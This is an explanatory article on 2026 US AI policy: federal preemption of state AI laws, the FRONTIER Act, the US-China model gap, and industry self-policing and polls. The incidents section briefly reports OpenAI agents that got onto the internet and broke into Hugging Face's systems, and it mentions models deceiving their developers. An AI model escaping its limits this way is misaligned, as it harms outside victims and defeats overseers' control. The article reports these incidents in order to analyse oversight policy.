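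Most of Hawley's other work on AI concerns families and jobs. In 2025 he introduced a bill with Blumenthal to keep minors from using AI companions, which are chatbots that imitate a friend or partner. He introduced another with Warner to make large employers report layoffs caused by AI. That September, he told a conference of nationalist conservatives that some technology leaders' ambition to transcend human limits was incompatible with the American belief in the dignity of ordinary people. This is a moral objection to the companies' goals, so passing safety tests would not resolve it.

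Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, would go further than Hawley's testing bill. In October 2025 he signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, organized the statement. Bannon has complained on his show, *War Room*, that opening a nail salon in Washington involves more regulation than building the most dangerous technology in history. On September 15, 2026, while Johnson was at the Capitol ruling out a moratorium, Bannon was speaking across town at a "Pro-Human AI Assembly" that also featured Sanders.

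Bannon and Sanders both distrust technology billionaires, but the statement Bannon signed has a clearer end point than the permanent ban in Sanders' bill. The statement still leaves Johnson's argument about China unanswered, because a ban in the United States alone would have the same disadvantage whoever proposed it.

Amy Kremer takes a more moderate position. She is a member of the Republican National Committee and chairs Humans First, a conservative grassroots movement against new data centers. She told Fox News that the country needed guardrails to protect children, workers and national security "while making sure China doesn't win the AI race." So she accepts Johnson's aim but disagrees with him about how much the companies should be given to achieve it.

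Kremer's main concern is who bears the cost of data centers. The administration's answer is its Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which participating companies promise to pay for the power and infrastructure their data centers need. Kremer thinks the pledge is too narrow. She objects to tax breaks, the loss of productive farmland, and eminent domain, the power to take private land for a project in exchange for compensation. She also wants residents to know which company is behind a project before officials approve it, "not after the deal is done."

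Yet Humans First opposes blanket moratoriums on data centers. This fits its belief in local control, because a national ban, like a federal order to build, would take the decision away from towns. Kremer differs here from Hawley, who called for a data center moratorium in November.

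## The proposed moratorium on state AI laws

Local control also divided Republicans in 2025, over a plan to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Ted Cruz, Mike Johnson and other Republican leaders supported this moratorium for much the same reasons they oppose a pause in AI development, above all competition with China. The Republicans who helped defeat the moratorium often agreed about China but did not want to give up their own states' laws.

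### The ten-year ban

In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee put the moratorium into Trump's budget bill. It barred states and local governments from enforcing almost any law that regulated AI models or automated decision systems. It exempted criminal penalties, laws that made AI easier to deploy, and general laws that treated AI like any other technology. The House passed the bill on May 22 by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for it, later said she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted no.

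The moratorium's supporters put it in a budget bill because such a bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority. But Senate rules require everything in a budget bill to concern federal spending or revenue, and a ban on state laws does not. Cruz's committee therefore rewrote the ban in June as a condition on federal money for internet infrastructure, Duffy reported in *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium from Trump agenda*. Cruz said the condition applied only to $500 million in new money. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, warned that the wording could endanger a $42 billion broadband program that states were already counting on. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that some Republicans also worried about that risk, while others thought their states had good AI laws.

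Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to preserve her state's ELVIS Act, a 2024 law that protects musicians and others from AI imitations of their voices. At the end of June she and Cruz agreed on a five-year moratorium that exempted laws on child safety and on the use of a person's name, image or voice. The exemption did not cover laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, so a company could have argued in court that a child safety law was too burdensome.

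Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day, saying it "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives." She joined Cantwell and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, in sponsoring an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate approved the amendment 99 to 1 at about 4:30 a.m. on July 1, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against it.

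The 99-1 margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Cruz voted for removal. StateScoop's *Senate kills off proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement* noted that the moratorium had lost virtually all its support before the vote. Senators had little reason to defend a provision that was about to fail. The moratorium still had powerful supporters outside Congress. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strike AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) lists Trump's technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios among them, and describes the moratorium as a top priority for Microsoft and Meta.

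### The case for overriding state laws

The most practical argument for a single national rule is that complying with many different state laws is expensive for small companies. Suppose a company spends $50,000 a year on lawyers and paperwork for each state with its own AI law. If 20 states have one, the company spends $1 million a year. That would be a negligible expense for Google, but a start-up with ten employees earning $200,000 each would spend half as much on compliance as on salaries.

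States can reduce this burden by exempting small companies, as California and New York did in the main parts of their frontier model laws. The argument is stronger for laws on hiring, lending or insurance, which may apply to any business that buys an AI product.

AI developers also usually train one model and offer it everywhere, so they have a reason to follow the strictest large state's rules nationwide. California's legislators can then make policy for Texans, who have no vote in California. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce partly to deal with this kind of problem.

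Supporters also point to the 1990s, when the internet grew quickly under light regulation and a federal moratorium on new internet taxes. That history shows Congress can restrain the states without harming an industry, although the 2025 ban would have restrained them far more.

### The case for leaving the states free

The main argument against the moratorium is that states are acting and Congress mostly isn't. After the vote, Cantwell said that Congress "can't just run over good state consumer protection laws," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. She gave robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars as examples of what states can deal with. Forty attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress in May 2025 that the ban would be "wholly destructive of reasonable state efforts to prevent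 known harms."

States can also try out rules before the whole country adopts them. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, made this argument in a letter that June. Later legislation provides some evidence for it. California's SB 53 defined a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan used nearly the same definition in their federal bill.

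A state that experiments with a rule and gets it wrong does some harm, but other states and Congress can learn from the mistake. Under the proposed 2025 ban, nobody would have learned much about AI rules for ten years, a very long time for this technology. The ban would also have blocked state laws without replacing them.

Republicans and Democrats opposed the moratorium for partly different reasons. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reports that the Republican dissenters objected to deepfakes, job losses and interference with states' rights. Josh Hawley also cited federalism, saying that states should be able to try different approaches. Blackburn's mention of conservatives reflected a common Republican complaint that technology companies suppress conservative views. Later in 2025, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis,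 called federal override "a subsidy to Big Tech" and said it would stop states from protecting political speech against online censorship.

Democrats talked more about consumers and discrimination. Jan Schakowsky, an Illinois representative, called the House ban a "giant gift to Big Tech." Her criticism resembled DeSantis's, but the two would write very different laws. The difference shows in Colorado's 2024 AI law, which required companies to take reasonable care that systems used for decisions such as hiring and lending did not discriminate. Many Democrats supported that aim, although Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, signed the law with reservations. The Trump administration argued that the law might force AI models to give false answers.

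Some opponents would accept a federal override on the right terms. Blackburn said in 2025 that Congress shouldn't block state laws until it had passed its own protections for children and privacy. In March 2026 she released a draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) described it as the most comprehensive federal AI bill proposed to date. The text from the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn includes a ban on minors using AI companions and a program for evaluating advanced AI.

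### The defense bill and the December 2025 order

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025. Trump wrote that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI instead of 50 state regimes (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). House leaders considered adding an override of state AI laws to the annual defense bill. Democrats and some Republicans objected, and the leaders had dropped the idea by early December.

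Trump signed an executive order on December 11 instead. No president can cancel a state law by executive order, so Trump told several agencies to put pressure on the states in other ways:

- The Justice Department was to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to list state laws it considered too burdensome. States on the list could lose some federal broadband money.
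- The Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission were to consider whether federal rules on disclosure and deception could override state ones.
- White House advisers were to draft a law for Congress that would preempt state AI laws but leave alone those on certain subjects, including child safety.

Each method has legal weaknesses. The Justice Department can argue that a state law interferes with interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court weakened that argument in 2023 by upholding a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, though nearly all the pork came from other states. The two commissions can override state laws only where Congress has given them the authority, and Congress passed their main statutes long before modern AI. Agencies that add new conditions to grants without permission from Congress can expect lawsuits.

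The threat may still have discouraged some states, because defending a law in court is expensive and rural areas want broadband, but it did not stop the largest ones. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act later that December, and by June 2026 Illinois had passed its own frontier safety bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The administration also pressured Republicans. In February 2026 the White House opposed a Utah bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia that would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans.

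In March the White House sent Congress the legislative framework that Trump had ordered. Latham & Watkins described it as calling for broad preemption and "light-touch" regulation by existing agencies. Colorado became the test case in court, as Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* explained in October.

At the end of November 2026, the privacy group EPIC was still fighting the administration and had contested every federal preemption move since the previous December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right that a president acting alone cannot erase state AI laws, but an agency can sometimes override state law if a federal statute gives it that power.

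### The Obernolte and Trahan bill

Obernolte and Trahan offered states and their supporters a set of federal rules, which the 2025 ban had lacked. They have published two versions, with an important difference between them.

The first, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, came out on June 4, 2026. It would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that "development" meant anything a developer did before deploying a model, so states could still have regulated chatbots already in use. In return, large developers would have had to write and carry out safety plans before releasing new models, and to report serious incidents. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) adds that the draft would have given the Commerce Department's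 AI testing center $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

The sponsors revised the AI safety parts over seven weeks and introduced them in July as the FRONTIER Act. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) limits the override to three subjects: public information about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how companies handle those risks, and reports of safety incidents. States could still pass laws to protect minors, regulate how businesses use AI, and decide what AI their own agencies buy. The bill would not affect New York's halt on data centers. But it drops the three-year limit, so the narrower override would last until Congress repealed it. In September, Roll Call still reported a three-year limit.

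The federal duties increase with a company's size, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

1. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would publish a report on the model when releasing it, and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.
2. A company that also had more than $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would publish and follow a safety framework. An outside auditor would check every year that it did so.
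3. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also hire a federally licensed organization to judge whether its safeguards were good enough.

"Good enough" means a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the licensed organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals only on new findings. No other official, including the president, could restrict a model on those grounds under a different law.

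This emergency power is stronger than anything in the California or New York laws. Outside an emergency, though, a company would decide for itself whether to release a risky model. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected to this in ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, because companies have strong reasons to release their models.

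### What would happen to California's SB 53

SB 53, California's law on safety disclosure by frontier AI developers, took effect in January 2026. If Congress had passed the House version of the moratorium in July 2025, California could still have passed the law but could not have enforced it until July 2035, and no federal requirement would have replaced it. The FRONTIER Act would also override most of SB 53, but it would set federal rules on the same subjects.

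| Part of SB 53 | Under the 2025 House ban | Under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Unenforceable for ten years | A similar federal duty replaces it |
| Incident reports to the state | Unenforceable for ten years | Reports go to the Commerce Department; California's attorney general can ask for copies |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Probably unenforceable for ten years | Probably survives; the bill has no equivalent |
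| Fines of up to $1 million per violation | None | Up to $1 million per violation per day; state attorneys general can sue |

As written, the federal version is stricter than SB 53 in several ways. It adds outside audits and larger fines, and it extends the safety framework requirement to companies that spend heavily on AI but don't yet earn much. It also keeps a role for state prosecutors, which matters if a president's appointees don't want to enforce the law.

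The timing is a worse problem, because the override would start at once while companies would have at least a year to publish their federal frameworks. The licensed assessments would take longer. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest companies would then have a year from the first suitable license to hire an assessor. If the department used all its time, the assessments might not begin for a year and a half or more. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that keeps state laws in force until the federal duties begin.

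The override's scope is also uncertain. It bars states from enforcing "new substantive obligations" on developers, and California could argue that a law already in force isn't new. According to Trahan's summary, the clause is aimed at SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois, but courts don't have to follow a sponsor's summary. Carson feared that courts would read the clause too broadly and apply it to laws protecting patients and consumers. The part on incident reporting gives that fear some support, because it covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without limiting them to catastrophes. The clause may also be too narrow for its purpose. Read literally, it would let a state ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models, as New York's legislature once tried to do, although a court might infer that Congress meant to stop that too.

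### Which Democrats accept the trade

Three Democrats, Trahan, Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, introduced the bill with Obernolte and two other Republicans. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Peters praised uniform standards over a "fifty-state patchwork," as a Republican might. Subramanyam was more reluctant. He called the bill imperfect and only a first step, but wanted something that could pass the current Congress and become law.

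Ted Lieu of California, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, who lead a House Democratic commission on AI, rejected the June draft on the day it appeared. They said it "does not meet the enormity of the moment," Roll Call reported. The AFL-CIO and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed the draft's override of state laws. Lieu said the commission spoke only for itself. He agreed with Trahan that regulation was urgent, but complained that she had not built enough agreement first, and promised House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries a separate plan by the end of the year. In September, Jeffries cited Trahan's work as an example of what Democrats were doing on AI.

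State legislators from both parties also objected. On June 16, 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent asked Congress to remove the override, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Michael Moore, a state senator from Trahan's state of Massachusetts, was among those who warned that a federal framework could weaken data privacy laws. The July version partly addresses that concern by letting states apply privacy law to businesses that use AI.

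Some outside critics changed their minds after July. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, had opposed the draft but endorsed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases. In another release from Capitol Releases, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, called the bill "meaningfully better" than the draft but said important issues remained. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the draft to be the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed, but harmful overall because it overrode so many state laws.

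Cantwell has not rejected preemption altogether. In September she demanded strong federal standards that included "independent testing and real safeguards." The FRONTIER Act provides for independent assessments but would not require models to pass a test before release, so it probably does not meet her condition. Another weakness is that the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the under secretary in charge of the system without Senate confirmation, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out. Democrats would be giving up state laws in return for enforcement by an official chosen by Trump's commerce secretary.

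Republican leaders have not embraced the bill either. In June, Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, supported preemption but said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee for AI legislation, not to Obernolte. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition to the draft from industry, labor and civil society groups.

The U.S. House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on July 23, and the bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Axios predicted in June that if Democrats won the House, their own framework would probably replace Trahan's as the main bill. Trump could veto that framework, but preemption is the one thing he has repeatedly asked Congress for on AI, so Democrats could offer it in exchange for mandatory testing. They would first have to agree on how strong the testing must be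 for them to give up the state laws.

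## What the evidence says on China, company self-policing and public opinion

The parties disagree partly about values, but three of their claims can be tested. Republican leaders say that a pause would let China overtake the United States and that AI companies can police themselves. Politicians in both parties say they speak for voters who are worried about AI.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

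On December 3, 2026, the best Chinese model that anyone could download was about three months behind the best American models on sale. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap using an index that combines many tests. The Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private, had first reached 93 days earlier. That closed model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

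The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4, and it grew by a day every day after that because Kimi stayed the same. A figure from release day therefore makes the follower look closer than it usually is.

Government testers found larger gaps earlier in the year. In May, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4, which it called the most capable Chinese model up to then, about eight months behind. Its next report, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), found that the Chinese model, from June 2026, roughly equaled OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers, so it did not have to trust the developer's scores.

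Britain's AI Security Institute looked only at hacking ability. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a gap of four to seven months between leading open-weight models and the frontier, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

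| Source | Date | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 3 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | 6 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4, general ability | 8 months |
| AISI | Summer 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Best Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |

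The measured gap between Chinese and American models depends at least as much on the choice of test as on the date. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored between 95 and 99 percent on three high school mathematics contests with public questions, about the same as the leading American models. On a private test, which asked models to rewrite programs in another programming language, it scored 42 percent, compared with 78 percent for GPT-5.5 and 80 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, and an easy test cannot separate two models that both get nearly everything right. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found that downloadable models trailed by more on private tests (eight to ten months) than on public ones (four to six months).

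Hacking tests also showed a substantial gap in July. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 got, on average, a little over halfway through a simulated attack on a company network. The best American models got almost nine-tenths of the way.

Some widely quoted figures show a small gap between US and Chinese AI, but they measure the difference in scores, not in time. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap had fallen from 9 percent in May to 6 percent in June. Caixin Global (2026) reported a 2.7 percent gap, citing Stanford University's AI Index. If the best score rises by 1 percent a month, a 6 percent gap equals six months, but if it rises by 3 percent a month, the same gap equals two.

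These estimates leave out models that companies have built but not released, so American companies may be further ahead than the figures suggest, though Chinese companies can hold models back too. A reasonable range for the 2026 gap between released American and Chinese models is three to eight months, and the lower estimates are mostly the more recent ones.

### Chips and copying

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the size of today's gap does not show how fast Chinese companies would advance if American ones stopped. They divide Chinese ability into two parts. One is homegrown and comes from China's own chips, researchers and data. The other comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage, help from American models, and distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. They single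 out distillation because it may matter a great deal and looks relatively easy to fix.

Distillation can bring Chinese companies close to the leading AI developer, but it cannot by itself put them ahead, even if the leader stops advancing. To overtake it, they would need to make their own advances, which depend heavily on chips.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story, the best chip that Chinese companies could buy under license in November 2026 was Nvidia's H200, which was no longer Nvidia's best. That month the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including those on chips that Chinese companies rent remotely in foreign data centers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies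 had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips, and that China was "probably many years behind." Bessent was defending his own administration's policy, but if he is even roughly right, Chinese companies would struggle to keep up their pace alone.

The chip limits and a crackdown on distillation could together leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026). But export controls also give China a reason to build its own chip industry, which could weaken the controls later.

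### A six-week delay and a one-year pause

A simple calculation separates the policies that could cost the United States its lead from those that could not. Call the present lead *g* months and the American delay *d* months. Let *r* be the speed of Chinese progress during the delay, where 1 is the normal speed and 0.5 is half of it. Then:

lead after the delay = *g* − (*r* × *d*)

The table applies this to a 45-day delay, which is the length of the review in Mark Warner's AI Safety Board bill, and to a one-year pause, which the Sanders and Casar bill might well produce.

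| Lead now | After 45 days, China at full speed | After 12 months, China at full speed | After 12 months, China at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 months ahead | 9 months behind | 3 months behind |
| 6 months | 4.5 months ahead | 6 months behind | Level |
| 8 months | 6.5 months ahead | 4 months behind | 2 months ahead |

With the short delay, the United States stays ahead in every row of the table. The table also overstates how far the delay would set companies back, because they could keep training during the review.

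With the one-year pause, American companies with a three-month lead would stay ahead only if Chinese progress fell below a quarter of its normal speed. With an eight-month lead, it would have to fall below two-thirds. If American companies fell behind, they might catch up after the pause because they would still have more chips.

Speaker Mike Johnson's warning is therefore a sound argument against a long pause by the United States alone, but a poor one against a few weeks of testing. It would be stronger, even against short delays, if private tests found that Chinese models matched the best unreleased American ones. It would be weaker if the new limits on chips and distillation widened the gap well beyond nine months, or if Chinese progress slowed sharply whenever American companies held models back.

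### China's own rules

China already checks many AI products before the public can use them. Since August 2023, a company that offers a chatbot able to influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies are expected to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and a model has to refuse at least 95 percent of those it is supposed to refuse.

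These rules are mostly about speech. Companies must uphold "core socialist values," and the standard also covers discrimination, privacy and commercial secrets. The 2023 rules exempt research that a company does not offer to the public, so they do not restrict training a more powerful model. In September 2025 Chinese officials published a governance framework that discusses losing control of AI, but it is not binding.

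CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models it tested, but much more often than American ones.

China's experience shows that a country can require approval before release and stay within months of the frontier. Nobody knows whether Chinese models would be better without that requirement. China also does not appear to require a demanding test for weapons or loss of control, so its experience can't be used to estimate how much such a test would burden American developers.

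### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two presidents discussed AI at a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026 and again in Shenzhen, China, on November 19.

In Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts valued the working groups. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and said Xi had also agreed to adopt its new name for AI (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

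The US and Chinese leaders agreed in Shenzhen to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The only rule Bessent described in any detail afterward was military. He told CNBC that humans should be involved in any military decision that uses AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. That rule is broader than the agreement Joe Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

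None of the reported agreements between the United States and China would slow the training of frontier models in either country. Bessent said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition," and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defense against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The incident channel is still useful. If an AI agent from one country breaks into a computer system in the other, officials can use the channel to explain that nobody ordered an attack. It also gives both governments some practice in reporting failures to each other, which any larger agreement would need. Obama's hope for a deal on basic safety measures is more plausible than it was before September, but neither government has accepted a limit that would require it to give something up.

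### Whether anyone could verify a pause

A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions is very hard to check from outside, because the evidence is in secret software and procedures. A limit on large training runs would be easier to check, because the chips and electricity they need are hard to hide.

Yonadav Shavit set out one method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

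1. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training.
2. The developer would keep enough information about the training to show how it had produced that model.
3. Inspectors would compare the two on a sample of chips, and would track chip sales so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

The method would need cooperation from chipmakers, and inspectors would have to work without learning commercial or military secrets. China would also have to let them check the chips it makes itself. A limit on training would miss some progress, since developers can improve a model by finding better methods or giving it more computing power after training.

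Inspectors would have to catch a violation before the cheater gained too much. Suppose they took four months to discover a secret Chinese project running at normal speed. American companies that began with a six-month lead could resume work still two months ahead, but with a three-month lead they would already be a month behind. A narrow lead therefore makes a verified agreement harder, just as it makes a unilateral pause riskier.

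A successful trial of such inspections in both countries would be strong evidence that a joint pause is practical. If China refused even to declare its largest data centers, the right conclusion would be that a pause is impractical.

### How companies kept their 2023 promises

The best evidence on self-policing comes from the companies' record on the commitments they gave the Biden White House. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring guide and graded 16 companies on what they had made public: the 15 that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in 2024.

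The 16 companies scored 53 percent on average, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where they averaged 17 percent and 11 scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may not match what they did. A company might guard its weights well but say little about it, partly to avoid helping thieves. The low security score is therefore weak evidence that the weights were unprotected, but good evidence that outsiders could not tell. Because the public cannot check whether companies kept their promise to protect the weights, that promise offers little reassurance.

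Lapses in the promised reports on new models are easier to judge. Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in March 2025 and published the first safety report about three weeks later, having described the earlier version as experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, saying the model was not at the frontier. Both companies had an argument for what they did, which is a problem when companies interpret the terms of their own promises.

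The Future of Life Institute published a broader set of grades in July 2025. Its panel of experts gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, so its choice of questions probably reflects its concerns, but it published the evidence behind the grades.

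Competition also affects what companies are willing to promise. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its own safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. Each decision makes sense for a company that thinks its rivals are less careful. Together they suggest that companies' safety promises are weakest when competition is closest and the promises matter most.

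### What the 2026 incidents reveal

A company can police itself only if it knows what its systems are doing. In the case Bernie Sanders cites, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice that its agents had got onto the internet.

OpenAI disclosed the July break-in at Hugging Face and paused training afterward, which suggests it was not set on hiding its failures. But the break-in had a victim outside the company, so OpenAI might not have been able to keep it secret for long. Incidents that stay inside a company's own network are a better test of candor, but outsiders can't count the ones a company doesn't disclose.

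California's SB 53 may also have done less to prompt these disclosures than it seems. The law requires reports of critical safety incidents, but it counts a loss of control only if someone is hurt or killed. A separate category covers models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. A break-in that injures nobody could fall outside both categories.

More disclosures do not necessarily mean that AI is becoming less safe, because companies were running many more agents in 2026 than a year earlier and looking harder for bad behavior. A rate, such as serious incidents per million hours of agent work, would be far more informative than a list of cases, but no law requires companies to publish such a rate.

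### The evidence in the companies' favor

The companies have sometimes accepted delays and restrictions for the sake of safety. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter protections against weapons misuse to its Claude Opus 4 model before establishing that the model needed them. In July, OpenAI postponed its first downloadable model in years to run more safety tests, then released it in August.

American companies have also let the government look closely at their models. For its July 2026 report, CAISI tested versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some of the safeguards switched off, to measure the models' full capabilities. The public cannot get those versions, so the developers presumably provided them, though no law required them to.

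Companies' record on safety spending is mixed. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligence. It dissolved the team responsible in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that much. Companies seldom publish comparable figures for what they spend on safety.

On balance, the companies do a good deal voluntarily, but they do it unevenly and can stop. Six of them signed an accord in September 2026 agreeing to hire outside auditors, which should produce better evidence. Critics of self-policing would have reason to reconsider if an auditor with full access found that companies kept their promises when it was expensive, for instance by holding back a finished model while a rival sold a similar one. If auditors instead found serious incidents that a company knew about and did not report, supporters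 would have reason to reconsider.

### What voters have told pollsters

Large majorities of Americans wanted AI rules well before the incidents of 2026. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and national security think tank, surveyed 3,128 adults from April 25 to May 5, 2025. Given a choice, 80 percent preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred developing AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules. Support for rules was 88 percent among Democrats and 79 percent among Republicans and among independents.

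This is the most useful of the 2025 polls for the dispute in Congress because the question mentioned a drawback of rules, slower development. But it did not mention a halt or ask people to imagine China going ahead. Someone who chose the rules could support Warner's testing bill and oppose Sanders's pause.

In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 adults, 58 percent worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21 percent worried more that it would go too far. In June 2025, Pew found that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

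The parties differed more over whom they trusted to regulate AI. Pew reported in November 2025 that 54 percent of Republicans, but only 36 percent of Democrats, had at least some trust in the United States to do so effectively. A Republican was in the White House, so these answers may reflect views of Trump as much as views of AI. They also suggest a difficulty for Democrats, whose voters want more regulation but have less confidence in the government that would carry it out.

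People in both parties worried about jobs. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults in August 2025, 71 percent were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. The question measured concern rather than support for any remedy, so politicians cannot fairly count the answers as support for testing bills.

Support for stopping superintelligence depends heavily on the options pollsters offer. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 adults in September and October 2025, 64 percent thought superhuman AI should either never be developed or not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable. That figure combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would accept the technology once it was proven safe. Sanders's bill would satisfy the first group, but the second might prefer the conditional ban that Steve Bannon endorsed.

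Opinion may well have shifted since these polls, especially after AI agents broke into other organizations' systems. The most informative new poll question would describe a specific policy and its main drawback, such as a one-year American pause while Chinese companies continued. If most Republicans and Democrats still supported a pause after hearing that, Johnson's position would be much further from the public's than the 2025 polls can show. If support fell sharply, Sanders would have less claim to speak for a majority.

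### Whether AI decides elections

People can hold strong opinions about AI and still vote on something else. Data centers, with their visible local costs, are the likeliest exception.

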